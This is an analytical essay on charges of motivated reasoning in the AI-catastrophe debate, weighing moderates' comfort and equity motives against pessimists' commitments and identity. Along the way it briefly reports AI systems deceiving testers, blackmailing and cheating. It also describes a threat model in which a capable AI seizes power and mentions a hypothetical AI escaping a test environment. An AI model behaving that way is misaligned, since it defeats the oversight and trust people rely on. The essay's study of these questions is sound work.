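# Charges of Motivated Reasoning in the Dispute over AI Catastrophe

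## What is being weighed, and what does each side accuse the other of?

Researchers, company executives and commentators who worry about advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Some put the chance at a few per cent, others above 90. Most of the argument concerns how AI systems behave and how companies and governments will handle them, but some of it concerns the people arguing. Each side sometimes accuses the other of what psychologists call motivated reasoning, saying that its members' estimates reflect what they would like to be true or what they would lose by changing their minds.

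The number in dispute is p(doom), a person's overall probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) collects some current figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), puts human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has said 10 to 20% for extinction, and Elon Musk has given figures as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly". These estimates are of different events, since Hubinger's covers only the next decade and Amodei's may include outcomes short of extinction. Axios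 also notes that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The figure alone therefore doesn't show how a person arrived at it.

### Two models and a weighted average

The core of the disagreement is whether AI development follows a benign model, in which catastrophe is unlikely, or a hard model, in which it is likely unless development stops or someone solves a very difficult problem.

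Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), describes an extreme version of each side's position. In the benign version, companies train AI systems to do what people ask, so the systems have no more source of dangerous impulses than a robot vacuum cleaner does. In the hard version, training on many different tasks teaches an AI that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and a capable enough system then takes control from humans. Amodei rejects the benign version because researchers have already seen AI systems deceive, blackmail and cheat. He also rejects the hard version because he thinks its proponents mistake a loose argument about incentives for a proof. He thinks training goes wrong in unpredictable ways and that some of the resulting behaviour could be both coherent and destructive, so catastrophe is a real risk but not inevitable.

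Real opinion therefore comes in more than two varieties, but the arithmetic is easiest with two. Write w_b for the weight a person gives the benign model, meaning her credence that it is the right one, and w_h for the weight she gives the hard model. The weights sum to 1. Write p_b and p_h for the probability of catastrophe on each model. Her p(doom) is then the weighted average:

P = w_b p_b + w_h p_h

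Suppose catastrophe has probability 0.05 if the benign model is right and 0.95 if the hard one is. A moderate takes AI catastrophe seriously but gives benign models substantial weight, here a credence of 0.5. A pessimist gives them very little, here 0.03.

Moderate: 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.50

Pessimist: 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92

These two people agree about what would happen if either model were right, so the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.92 comes from the weights they give the models. With these numbers, moving one percentage point of weight from the hard model to the benign one lowers a person's p(doom) by 0.9 of a percentage point.

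There is also a ceiling. Because p_h can't exceed 1, P can't exceed w_b p_b + (1 − w_b), which simplifies to:

P ≤ 1 − w_b(1 − p_b)

The moderate's p(doom) cannot exceed 0.525 while she gives the benign model half her credence. Even if a pessimist persuaded her that the hard model means certain death, her estimate would barely move. Anyone who accepts a 0.05 risk on the benign model and still wants to hold p(doom) at 0.95 or more must give that model a weight of about 0.05 or less. Near-certainty of catastrophe therefore requires a reason for almost dismissing the benign model, and the quarrel about motives starts with that dismissal.

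The example is simplified. A real pessimist might also put the probability of catastrophe under the benign model above 0.05, and then part of the disagreement would be about that probability rather than the weights. Most public figures are also far from the pessimist's position. On these numbers, a p(doom) of 10% corresponds to a weight of about 0.94 on the benign model, and 25% to about 0.78.

### The two charges

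The strongest form of the charge against the moderate is that she wants the benign model to be true. If it is, she and her family have a future, her research was worth doing, and a job at an AI company is nothing to be ashamed of. Her critics argue that the evidence is far too thin to require giving the model a weight of a half rather than a twentieth, so something other than evidence led her to choose a half, and comfort and career are the obvious candidates.

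Raymond Arnold, in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024), reports a real version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who complains that people build plans for dealing with AI on questionable assumptions. Some of them admit the assumption is questionable but plan around it anyway, because they think everyone is doomed if it fails. Others find what Arnold calls "cope-y reasons" to treat the assumption as plain good sense ("cope" is internet slang for a belief people adopt because the alternative hurts). Only the second habit is a fault in weighing evidence. A person can give the benign model a weight of 0.03 and still plan for it because she thinks her plans make no difference otherwise, while her p(doom) stays at 0.92. She makes an error if planning for the benign model gradually raises the weight she gives it.

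Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a version of the charge in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site, they argue that the prospect of riches and the glory of invention draw AI researchers onward when they ought to be deeply worried.

The charge against the pessimist is that he has too much invested in predicting catastrophe. He has publicly warned of it for years, his friends share the belief, and he sees himself partly as someone who notices what others refuse to see. He would lose much of what the belief gives him if he raised the probability he assigns to the benign model to 0.3. And if the evidence is too weak to require a probability of 0.5, it is also too weak to require 0.03.

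Amodei makes this charge too. He warns against "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, often through sensationalist social media accounts, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He also argues that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often a clean-sounding story about AI behaviour turns out to be wrong. The merit of that argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

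Both charges assume that the evidence doesn't determine the weights, so both could be true. Showing that the moderate chose 0.5 because it was comfortable would not show that 0.03 is right.

### Motivated reasoning and its look-alikes

Motivated reasoning is largely unconscious reasoning in which wanting a conclusion affects how a person seeks, judges or remembers evidence. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) traces the standard account to the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished accuracy goals (wanting to be right) from directional goals (wanting to reach a particular answer). A person can have both, and psychologists usually call reasoning "motivated" only when the directional goal dominates. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before moving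 to alignment, describes how this might feel from the inside. Herd thinks that people feel a flicker of discomfort at a thought that might lead to admitting an error, and that their attention shifts before they have consciously faced it.

People engaged in motivated reasoning keep up what Hutmacher and colleagues call an illusion of objectivity. They need justifications that look sound to themselves, and they believe the result, whereas a liar's private view differs from the public one. Coxon's resignation post contains an accusation closer to lying. As Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, their published words understate the weight they give the hard model, though that weight may itself be sound. Zvi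 Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to Amodei's essay, likewise calls Amodei's framing an attempt to look like "a sensible middle ground", which, taken literally, is also a complaint about presentation.

Confirmation bias is broader than motivated reasoning, because it means favouring what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. A pessimist who badly wants to be wrong can still dismiss good news because it doesn't fit. A classic laboratory puzzle shows the difference. The experimenter states a rule, for instance that every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other, and asks which cards to turn over to test it. An even-numbered card is worth turning, since a vowel on its back would break the rule. In a meta-analysis of 228 experiments that Herd cites, only about 25% of people chose the card of that kind. People have no stake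 in a rule about vowels, so wishing can't explain the failure. Dawson and colleagues then gave people a rule they had reason to dislike, for example one implying that they might die early. By Herd's account, roughly 50% looked properly for disconfirming evidence, compared with 15% otherwise, and this difference is due to motivated reasoning.

A selection effect does not require faulty reasoning. People who find the hard model convincing are more likely to take up AI safety work, and people who find it silly are more likely to spend their careers making AI more capable. A survey could then find a large gap in p(doom) between the two professions even if every respondent had weighed the evidence without error before choosing a job. Amodei's remark about the least sensible voices rising to the top is partly a claim about selection, because it concerns which pessimists got an audience.

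Two people with nothing at stake can also read the same evidence and reach very different conclusions because they started from very different assumptions, say about how often new technologies have turned out to be controllable. From the outside this can look just like bias because, as Hutmacher and colleagues point out, what people want to be true is often what they already believe.

### Presence, influence and size

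The accusation "She only thinks that because of her job" contains three claims: that the motive exists (presence), that it affected the weight she gives a model (influence), and that it changed that weight enough to matter (size).

Most of the evidence people offer concerns whether someone has a motive. For example, people suspect that warnings from inside an AI company are marketing, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful and therefore valuable. Coxon told Axios, for *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he left two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a decent answer to the charge of a financial motive, but it leaves open whether he had others, such as loyalty to worried friends. A critic who established such a loyalty would still have to show that it changed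 Coxon's estimate of the risk.

People can have a motive for a belief without that motive having produced it, and this happens more often than accusers tend to allow. An engineer, for example, may hold shares in an AI company because she had already concluded that AI was manageable. Hutmacher and colleagues stress that people don't simply come to believe whatever they want, even when all the preconditions for motivated reasoning are present. People also want to be accurate, and enough contrary evidence can force them to change their minds. One person's motives can also conflict. A pessimist may value his standing among pessimists and also long for the cures that advanced AI might bring.

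A charge of motivated reasoning needs an estimate of how far the motive shifted the weight. Suppose comfort raised the moderate's weight on the benign model. If she would otherwise have said 0.45, her p(doom) should have been about 0.55 instead of 0.50, and hardly anyone would act differently. If she would have said 0.10, it should have been 0.86, and the bias badly distorted her estimate. The same applies to the pessimist. If he would have given the benign model a weight of 0.05 without his attachment to his cause, his p(doom) should have been about 0.91. If he would have given it 0.40, it should have been 0.59. The motive influenced the weight in all four cases, but the size of the effect differed. Herd offers rough estimates of how far biases shift a belief, ranging from slight to overwhelming depending on how careful the thinker is.

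### Why the subject invites such charges

According to Hutmacher and colleagues, motivated reasoning is common where information is ambiguous, because people can easily interpret such information to suit themselves. Practical experience also limits it. For example, an athlete who overrates her talent finds out at the next race. AI forecasts face few such checks. Nobody has yet observed an AI system that outclasses humans at everything, so there is little direct evidence of how one would behave, and both sides can use what exists. When testers catch a model deceiving them, a moderate can point to the success of the testing and a pessimist to the deception.

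Feedback on predictions of AI catastrophe comes late, if at all. Herd draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition can be trusted when the environment has stable regularities, the expert has had plenty of practice, and feedback is quick and clear. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but long-range geopolitical forecasting doesn't, and Herd puts questions about the impact of AI in the same class as such forecasting. A year without a catastrophe does little to settle the dispute, because a pessimist can hold that the danger begins only with systems more capable than the current ones.

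The rest of the work consists of judgement calls, and people make some of them before looking at any evidence. Herd compares two estimates from 2022. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for disaster: someone builds advanced AI, it gets dangerous levels of power, its goals are wrong, nobody corrects them, it seeks power, and the result is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying his probabilities gave about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Soares listed three things that must all happen for success: the state of the world allows a good deployment, researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations in charge function well enough to use the solution. He put p(doom) above 90%.

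The choice of list can greatly change the estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each of Carlsmith's six steps has a probability of 0.6, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the probability of disaster is about 5%. If each of Soares's three conditions has a probability of 0.45 on the same basis, the probability of success is about 9%, and disaster is about 91%. Neither 0.6 nor 0.45 is an extreme estimate. Someone who hoped for one of the two answers could choose the list that leads to it and then estimate every probability in good faith.

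## Do moderates believe in benign outcomes because it is comfortable or pays?

People who accuse moderates of motivated reasoning usually point to hope, money, or the wish to avoid a frightening thought. Researchers have studied hope a good deal, but very little of their work concerns AI.

### Arnold's puzzle exercise

The closest thing to an experiment on AI researchers is an informal one that Arnold describes in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*. He was testing a planning workshop and used the puzzle game Baba Is You. Players normally learn how a level works by moving things around. Arnold instead told participants to write a complete plan before making any move, put a probability on each step, and try to solve the level on the first attempt. They had to guess about any part of the level they didn't understand.

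Three junior alignment researchers did this, each alone with Arnold. Two were new to the game and got through the first couple of levels without much difficulty before reaching a harder one. The third had played before and started further in. Each studied the hard level for a while and decided that it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true. Each gave that assumption a probability of about 70%, but it was false and the plan failed. The same thing happened with a second assumption and then a third, though one researcher went down to 60% on a later attempt. All nine predictions were wrong. Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and got similar results, with confidence as high as 90%.

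Suppose the researchers were well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and suppose the nine predictions were independent. The chance that all nine would fail is then:

0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00002, or about 2 in 100,000

The guesses were probably not independent, because one person's three guesses about the same level may share a mistake. If each researcher's three attempts had to succeed or fail together, there were only three separate failures. The chance of all three is 0.3³, or about 3 in 100, so overconfidence is still a better explanation than bad luck.

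Whether wishing caused the overconfidence is harder to say. What struck Arnold most was that participants said out loud that the level was impossible without the assumption, often added that they wouldn't normally think it likely, and then said 70% anyway. That does look like wishing. But there is also a respectable way to reach 70%. The designers of a puzzle game make sure that each level has a solution, so ruling out the alternatives is a good reason to believe in whatever remains. Take a player who would normally give her assumption 10%, and who thinks that if it is false, there is only a 5% chance of a solution she has overlooked. She knows that the level can be solved. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her assumption a new probability of:

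0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

If she had allowed a 50% chance of an overlooked solution, the answer would have been about 0.18. So the researchers may simply have overestimated how thoroughly they had searched, which doesn't require wishful thinking. This excuse gets weaker with each attempt, since after two failures they should have learned that they were missing things.

Nobody has guaranteed that the problem of AI has a solution, so this excuse doesn't work for someone who judges an assumption more likely because her plan for AI needs it.

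Arnold later ran the exercise with a mix of younger and more experienced AI safety people, several of whom leaned pessimistic, and he thinks this group did better overall. One got the plan right on the first try. Another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, estimated about a 50% chance of success on each of three attempts and apparently failed every time, which would happen to a calibrated person about one time in eight. This doesn't show that pessimists are better calibrated, since the group also had more experience.

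Bob came away unsure whether he believed in long-term planning at all, and alarmed at how many people talk as if they can see several steps ahead. His doubts are a problem for pessimists too, because arguments for catastrophe also run many steps beyond anything people have tested. A pessimist can answer that a plan is more fragile than a prediction of failure. If ten parts of a safety plan must all work and each has a 70% chance, the plan succeeds about 3% of the time. This is a fair point about plans whose parts must all work, but the hard and benign models differ on whether making AI safe requires such a plan.

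The exercise had a handful of participants and no control group, such as players who knew that some levels had no solution. It tested planning in a toy world, and none of the participants estimated how much weight to give a model of AI. Arnold points out that puzzles are more counterintuitive than most real situations but also clearer, with definite feedback at the end. He directs his warning at theorists, people who experiment on current AI systems, and people in policy, so he doesn't treat the fault as unique to moderates.

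### What psychologists know about optimism

Psychologists since Neil Weinstein have found that people underestimate how likely bad things are to happen to them. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, asked 32 young adults to estimate the chance of each of 80 bad events, such as a burglary or a car accident, happening to them and to the average person. The participants then saw each event's actual frequency and later estimated both chances again. Most (84%) put their own risk below the average person's. They also changed their estimates of their own risk more when the actual figure was good news than bad news.

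Tali Sharot and her colleagues think that this asymmetric updating sustains optimism despite contrary evidence. A moderate who updated this way would become noticeably more hopeful when a safety test went well and only slightly less hopeful when an AI model deceived its testers. She would gradually give more weight to the benign model even if the news was evenly mixed.

The result was less clear for estimates of the average person's risk. When Garrett and Sharot defined good news as a figure lower than the participant's estimate for the population, the bias in updating that estimate disappeared once they controlled for other differences between good-news and bad-news trials. The bias remained when they defined good news as a figure lower than the participant's estimate of their own risk. This matters because the probability of AI catastrophe is more like a population figure than like one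 person's chance of being burgled.

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that even the result for personal risk might be an artefact of the method. In their simulations, people who update rationally can appear optimistic in this task. If the method produces the effect, people should appear pessimistic about pleasant events, because good news then means a higher probability. They reported this pattern and found no evidence of optimistic updating across five experiments.

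Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, attributed Shah and colleagues' findings to their choice of events. If most events are uncommon, people who guess too high can be wrong by more than people who guess too low, so they have more room to correct their estimates. For an event with a true frequency of 20%, an overestimate can be off by up to 80 points, but an underestimate by at most 20. This exaggerates the response to good news when the events are unpleasant, and to bad news when they are pleasant. Garrett and Sharot simulated people who guess at random and found that the events Shah and colleagues had used produced this false pattern every time. They then ran a new study with events whose frequencies centred on 50%, and found optimistic updating for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

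The size of the effect matters for the charge against moderates. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (2017) compared people's actual changes of mind with what Bayes' rule required. Bad news moved them about one percentage point less than good news did, when it should have moved them about one point more, a bias of roughly two points per item. That would hardly matter to someone with a p(doom) of 0.50 unless it built up over years, and an experiment of this kind can't show whether it does. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* found widespread "conservatism", in which people change their minds less than the evidence warrants. This would tend to keep both moderates and pessimists close to where they started.

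Psychologists still disagree about optimism bias. If people also responded more strongly to low numbers for events they didn't care about, wanting an outcome couldn't explain the difference. Burton, Shah, Harris and Hahn reported such an effect. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, looked for it in 100 people, using events like buying laundry detergent, and didn't find it. Anyone who cites optimism bias against moderates is relying on an effect that is small when measured and that specialists dispute exists at all.

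### A risk that everyone shares

People are often hopeful about their own lives and gloomy about society. *Understanding Collective Discontents* reports that 82% of Dutch people said they were happy with their personal life, while about three-quarters believed society was moving in the wrong direction. *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright* (2026) notes that people in the United States, Canada, France, Britain and Turkey imagine a worse future for their country than for themselves, but Chinese respondents expect both to be bright.

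Covid was a shared danger that also threatened each person separately. In *Public perceptions of health and economic impacts during COVID-19*, a survey of the United States, Britain and Germany, 66% of respondents thought they had suffered less economic damage than their country. Only 15.9% thought their country had suffered less than the world, and 73.1% thought the two had suffered equally. So most of the optimism disappeared when people compared one large group with another.

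Extinction leaves even less room for people to think themselves safer than others. A careful driver can believe that road deaths are common and that she will escape them, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone must expect to die too, though she might hope to survive a lesser catastrophe. Her own risk from extinction is the same as the world's, so optimism about her own life would lower her estimate and pessimism about society would raise it. The research gives no good reason to expect either effect to be stronger.

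The charge of optimism bias against moderates has two further problems. In the laboratory, experimenters know the real frequency of burglary and can measure how far people underestimate it, but no one has such a figure for AI catastrophe. And a bias that nearly everyone shares can't by itself explain why one person says 0.50 and another 0.92, because moderates would have to be more prone to it than pessimists.

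### Shares, salary and the next job

Money differs from optimism as a motive because some people have much more of it at stake than others. Consider an employee of an AI company who holds shares worth $2 million. If she accepted the hard model, she would probably conclude that her company should stop building more powerful systems, and her shares could then lose most of their value. Keeping the benign model carries no matching financial penalty, because if it is wrong, she won't be alive to lose money. A salary creates a similar pressure, since she could lose it by making trouble. The prospect of a job can also affect people outside the labs, such as an independent researcher who hopes to join one.

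Some employees have written openly about this. Joe Carlsmith, whose 2022 estimates came up earlier, left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* lists ways the job might distort his views, including reliance on a certain salary, ownership of shares, and a workplace that may be something of an echo chamber. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall, and to keep talking to people with different views, but he accepted that some risk would remain. He had also published his main views on AI before joining, so outsiders can check whether they change.

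A reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking shares at all. Another Anthropic employee commented under the post that his own shares, half of which he had pledged to charity, didn't affect his decisions much. He wasn't sure he had ever thought about them when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. This is a good objection, because an employee whose shares did sway him might honestly say the same.

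The employee also thinks that a person's social and professional surroundings distort their views far more than shares do, and that just choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco has easily ten times the effect. He offers no measurements, but if he is right, critics who concentrate on money are focusing on the most visible motive and missing a more important one. He adds that someone who gives their shares away still wants the company to prosper if they expect colleagues to donate large sums to good causes.

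A spouse's shares can also create a conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to the president of Anthropic. In 2024 he announced that he was joining a policy think tank. In the discussion of that post, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Adam Scholl asked whether he was worried that he might be among the ten or so people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky replied that he had a significant conflict of interest "that isn't going away". He said selling the shares would make little difference, because he could not claim to be impartial about a company his wife helps to run.

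These statements show that the motive exists, but not that it changed anyone's estimate. Carlsmith still puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and believes he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic. These are hardly the opinions his employer would have chosen for him, though his estimate might have been even higher if he worked elsewhere. Better evidence would come from comparing employees with similar people outside the companies, or from employees who resign and give up their shares.

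### Fear, denial and keeping quiet

Igor Ivanov uses five invented characters to describe the psychology of people who dismiss the risk, though he says there are also rational arguments for dismissing it. One character, a manager at a technology company, avoids thinking about catastrophe because it threatens his career and the house he wants to buy. He also knows that his PR department would object if he talked about it. Another is a scientist who learned in childhood to deny whatever made him anxious, and who gets angry when a journalist raises the subject. A young researcher plans to present slides on existential risk but skips them after hearing two confident speakers, then tells herself that the experts probably know better.

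The remaining two characters have no obvious motive. A podcast host doesn't believe in a catastrophe because he can't picture how it would happen. A software developer finds people who warn about AI too emotional and ignores them, as he ignores climate activists. Both may be reasoning badly, but not necessarily because they want the benign model to be true. Ivanov's characters are plausible, but he made them up, so they can't show how common any of these habits are. The characters also fit a moderate with a p(doom) of 0.50 rather poorly, because she hasn't dismissed the risk.

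In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares complains instead that many people who understand the danger, especially in policy work, hide how worried they are. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

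Most of Soares's evidence concerns how audiences react to blunt warnings. Of seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached about their book, five praised it strongly. He admits that the evidence is partly filtered, since most people who work in AI declined to comment. He also describes arguing with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill on AI safety reports. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it hadn't been frank enough about extinction. He concedes that the bill's failure didn't favour either view. None of this shows how many people privately think the danger is greater than they admit.

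Suppose three colleagues say in public that the risk is 10%. Anna privately thinks it is 50% but doesn't want to sound extreme. Ben has talked himself down to 10% because a higher figure upsets him. Carla has weighed the evidence fairly and thinks 10% is right. Only Ben is engaged in motivated reasoning, but a listener hears the same number from all three. Soares's advice to speak up would change only what Anna says. One reader who rejected the view that everyone will die agreed with Soares about speaking plainly, and said that people with more moderate beliefs should state them with the same confidence.

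Understatement can still affect beliefs. Ivanov's young researcher began by leaving out her fears and ended up doubting them. Anna's silence can also lead a fourth colleague, who trusts published estimates, to underestimate the risk without any motive of her own.

### Is a 50% chance of catastrophe a comfortable belief?

Moderates can reply that if they simply believed whatever felt best, their estimates should be close to zero. A person who puts p(doom) at 50% thinks that she and everyone she loves are as likely as not to suffer a catastrophe, and even 10% is far more danger than most people would accept from any other technology. Carlsmith wrote that part of him felt heavy about his new job because he doesn't think humanity is ready for what it involves.

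This is a good reply to the claim that comfort alone determines what moderates think, but a weaker one to the claim that comfort has lowered their estimates, since a frightening belief can still be a relief compared with the alternative. A patient who fears she has an 86% chance of dying would be glad to hear that it is 50%. Similarly, a moderate whose p(doom) fell by the same amount could be sincerely alarmed by the lower figure and still have reached it through wishful thinking.

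A middling estimate of the risk may also be comfortable. A safety researcher who put the risk at 1% might wonder whether her work was needed, and at 99% she might wonder whether it could help. At 50%, her work seems both necessary and useful. But if comfort can explain an estimate of 1% and an estimate of 50% equally well, neither estimate is evidence that someone believes it because it is comfortable.

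We can't tell much about whether an estimate is too low from how alarming it is. The moderate's 0.50 is much too low if the evidence about AI supports 0.86, even if her estimate distresses her. If the evidence supports 0.10, her estimate is much too high, and a wish for comfort is a poor explanation for it.

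## Do pessimists dismiss benign outcomes because of identity, past commitments or drama?

A wish for comfort can't easily explain why someone expects AI to kill everyone, so critics of pessimists point to past commitments, identity or a taste for drama. Psychologists have studied the effects of commitment at length, though later work has cast doubt on some of their most famous results. The evidence about identity and drama comes mostly from people describing their own circles.

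### Rewards for alarm

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, thinks warnings of extinction are based more on science fiction than on science. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, he says he has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, get some attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. He thinks some of them then continue because of commitment and consistency bias, which makes people feel obliged to stick to what they said earlier.

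Ng lists other rewards for spreading fear. Large companies can use it to push for rules that burden competitors, including those that release their models openly, and entrepreneurs can use it to attract investors. A company can promise that its own product will be the safe one, and a person who campaigns for a safety law can later sell help complying with it.

Most of these rewards are of little use to a pessimist. A company that advertises safe AI needs its customers to believe that safe AI is possible, and investors won't make money from a technology that governments have banned. The rewards better suit moderates, who say that AI is dangerous but a careful company may be able to manage it. Someone who exaggerates a danger to win customers may also be lying rather than deceiving themselves. That leaves attention and the wish to be consistent as possible motives for the pessimist.

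Ng doesn't name anyone who became more alarmist in this way or estimate how many people have. A selection effect could also explain what he saw, if journalists quote whoever sounds most worried. Ng says a specific person's motives are "hard to guess", so he usually argues about policies instead. He also discloses his strong sympathy for the AI community and open-source software.

### How commitment affects later estimates

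In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) asked some people to write down an initial estimate before learning more, which made their final beliefs substantially less accurate. These people neglected new information that challenged their first opinion. Falk and Zimmermann think that an internal desire to act consistently explains this well. In an earlier experiment (Falk and Zimmermann 2011), people valued consistency in others and expected others to value it in them. A public figure therefore has both a social and an internal reason to stick to an estimate.

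If writing down a number is enough to commit someone to it, however, the effect should apply to moderates too. Amodei has published an estimate of 25% and would also have to explain himself if he changed it. Carlsmith published 5% and later doubled it, so commitment doesn't make revision impossible. Commitment would tend to keep people near their first estimate, but it can't explain why pessimists' first estimates were so high.

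A different line of research concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. In a typical experiment, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The theory predicts that students who freely chose to write it will move further towards the essay's position than students who were told to, because they can't blame the experimenter. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and found no significant difference between the two groups. The earlier study it was modelled on had found a very large difference, with only ten people in each group.

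Vaidis and colleagues did find a difference between people who wrote against their own opinion and people who wrote a neutral essay. So arguing for a position may still help persuade the writer of it, perhaps because they think of good arguments while writing. A pessimist who spends a year writing a book about catastrophe could become more convinced in this way, and so could a moderate who spends it writing a company's safety plan. Unlike the people in the experiment, though, neither would be arguing against their own opinion.

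The most famous example of people holding a belief more strongly after it fails is a flying-saucer group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and said that aliens would rescue her followers first. Three psychologists who infiltrated the group reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that the believers became more convinced when nothing happened and began seeking converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses newly unsealed archives to argue that their account is largely false. By his account, the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and afterwards Martin recanted and the group dissolved. He also says the researchers interfered heavily and even fabricated psychic messages.

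Researchers who looked for the same pattern elsewhere mostly didn't find it. A Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm after a failed prediction, and Jehovah's Witnesses sought fewer converts after theirs. Some influential reviews had concluded that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly answers that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that fall apart, and that two of the five survivors listed in one review had disintegrated immediately. If he is right, a clear failure often changes believers' minds. Critics who expect AI pessimists to become more certain after every failed prediction are relying on a poor example.

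### Experts who were almost right

People have more room to defend a forecast when its failure is less obvious. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting forecasts from political experts and recording what they said when events went against them. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (1998), he found that experts readily accepted claims that history had nearly gone the other way when this let them defend their own forecasts as "almost right". Experts with a strong need for closure and simplicity were especially likely to use this defence.

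Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's later book, reports that experts often said a near miss shouldn't count against them, but almost none of them extended the same excuse to other people. Some said they had made "the right mistake", since it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for such excuses, but the "hedgehogs", his name for experts who explain the world through one big idea, still scored poorly. A chapter summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, adds the excuse that the forecast was right but the timing was off.

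A pessimist could use all of these excuses. He could describe an AI system that broke out of a test environment as a near miss, and a quiet year as a delay. Sometimes he would be right, because near misses do happen and a late catastrophe is still a catastrophe. "Better safe than sorry" can be an excellent reason to take precautions against a 10% risk, but it doesn't justify calling the risk 90%. Moderates can make excuses too, such as saying that a failed safeguard almost worked. Tetlock ended his 1998 paper by considering how differently people can judge a willingness to entertain near misses, so using the near-miss excuse doesn't by itself prove that an expert is reasoning badly.

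Tetlock's main finding was that experts were overconfident. He told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. A pessimist whose p(doom) is 0.92 and an engineer who is 95% sure that AI will turn out fine could both be overconfident in this way without having a motive.

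The charge of commitment is easiest to apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they came to give the benign model a weight of 0.3, their p(doom) would be 0.68, using the same illustrative probabilities as before (0.05 and 0.95). They would then have to tell their readers that the outcome in the title is only probable. Wanting to avoid that embarrassment is a plausible motive for resisting good news.

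But the title can't explain why the authors came to believe its claim. Yudkowsky was making arguments of this kind long before ChatGPT, and people choose such titles because they are already sure. Commitment could at most explain why the authors failed to change their minds later. To show that it did, a critic would first need evidence that should have changed them.

### Why a pessimist might not welcome good news

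Pessimists often say that they would love to be wrong. Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this can mean two things. A pessimist would surely like to learn that catastrophe won't happen, if his forecast was reasonable when he made it, but he may be much less happy to learn that the forecast was unreasonable even then.

If researchers invented a method that reliably makes AI systems safe, a pessimist could celebrate, since nobody could have known about the method in advance. If a critic instead showed him that one step in his argument never followed from the one before, his p(doom) might fall by the same amount, but he would have to accept that he had reasoned badly for years about the subject he cares about most. Violet Hour thinks this hurts most for people who identify with their ability to reason well or with the special merits of their community.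 They might also have to conclude that their work was less worthwhile than they had thought. A commenter on Violet Hour's post added that a pessimist's reputation or career can depend on his pessimism even if he consciously prefers the hopeful outcome.

Outsiders could test the charge that a pessimist dismisses benign outcomes because of identity. A pessimist with this bias should accept hopeful news about the world more readily than equally strong criticism of his reasoning. If he resists both to the same degree, pride is a poor explanation. Finding equally strong examples of each is hard, because the critic and the pessimist will probably disagree about how strong they are.

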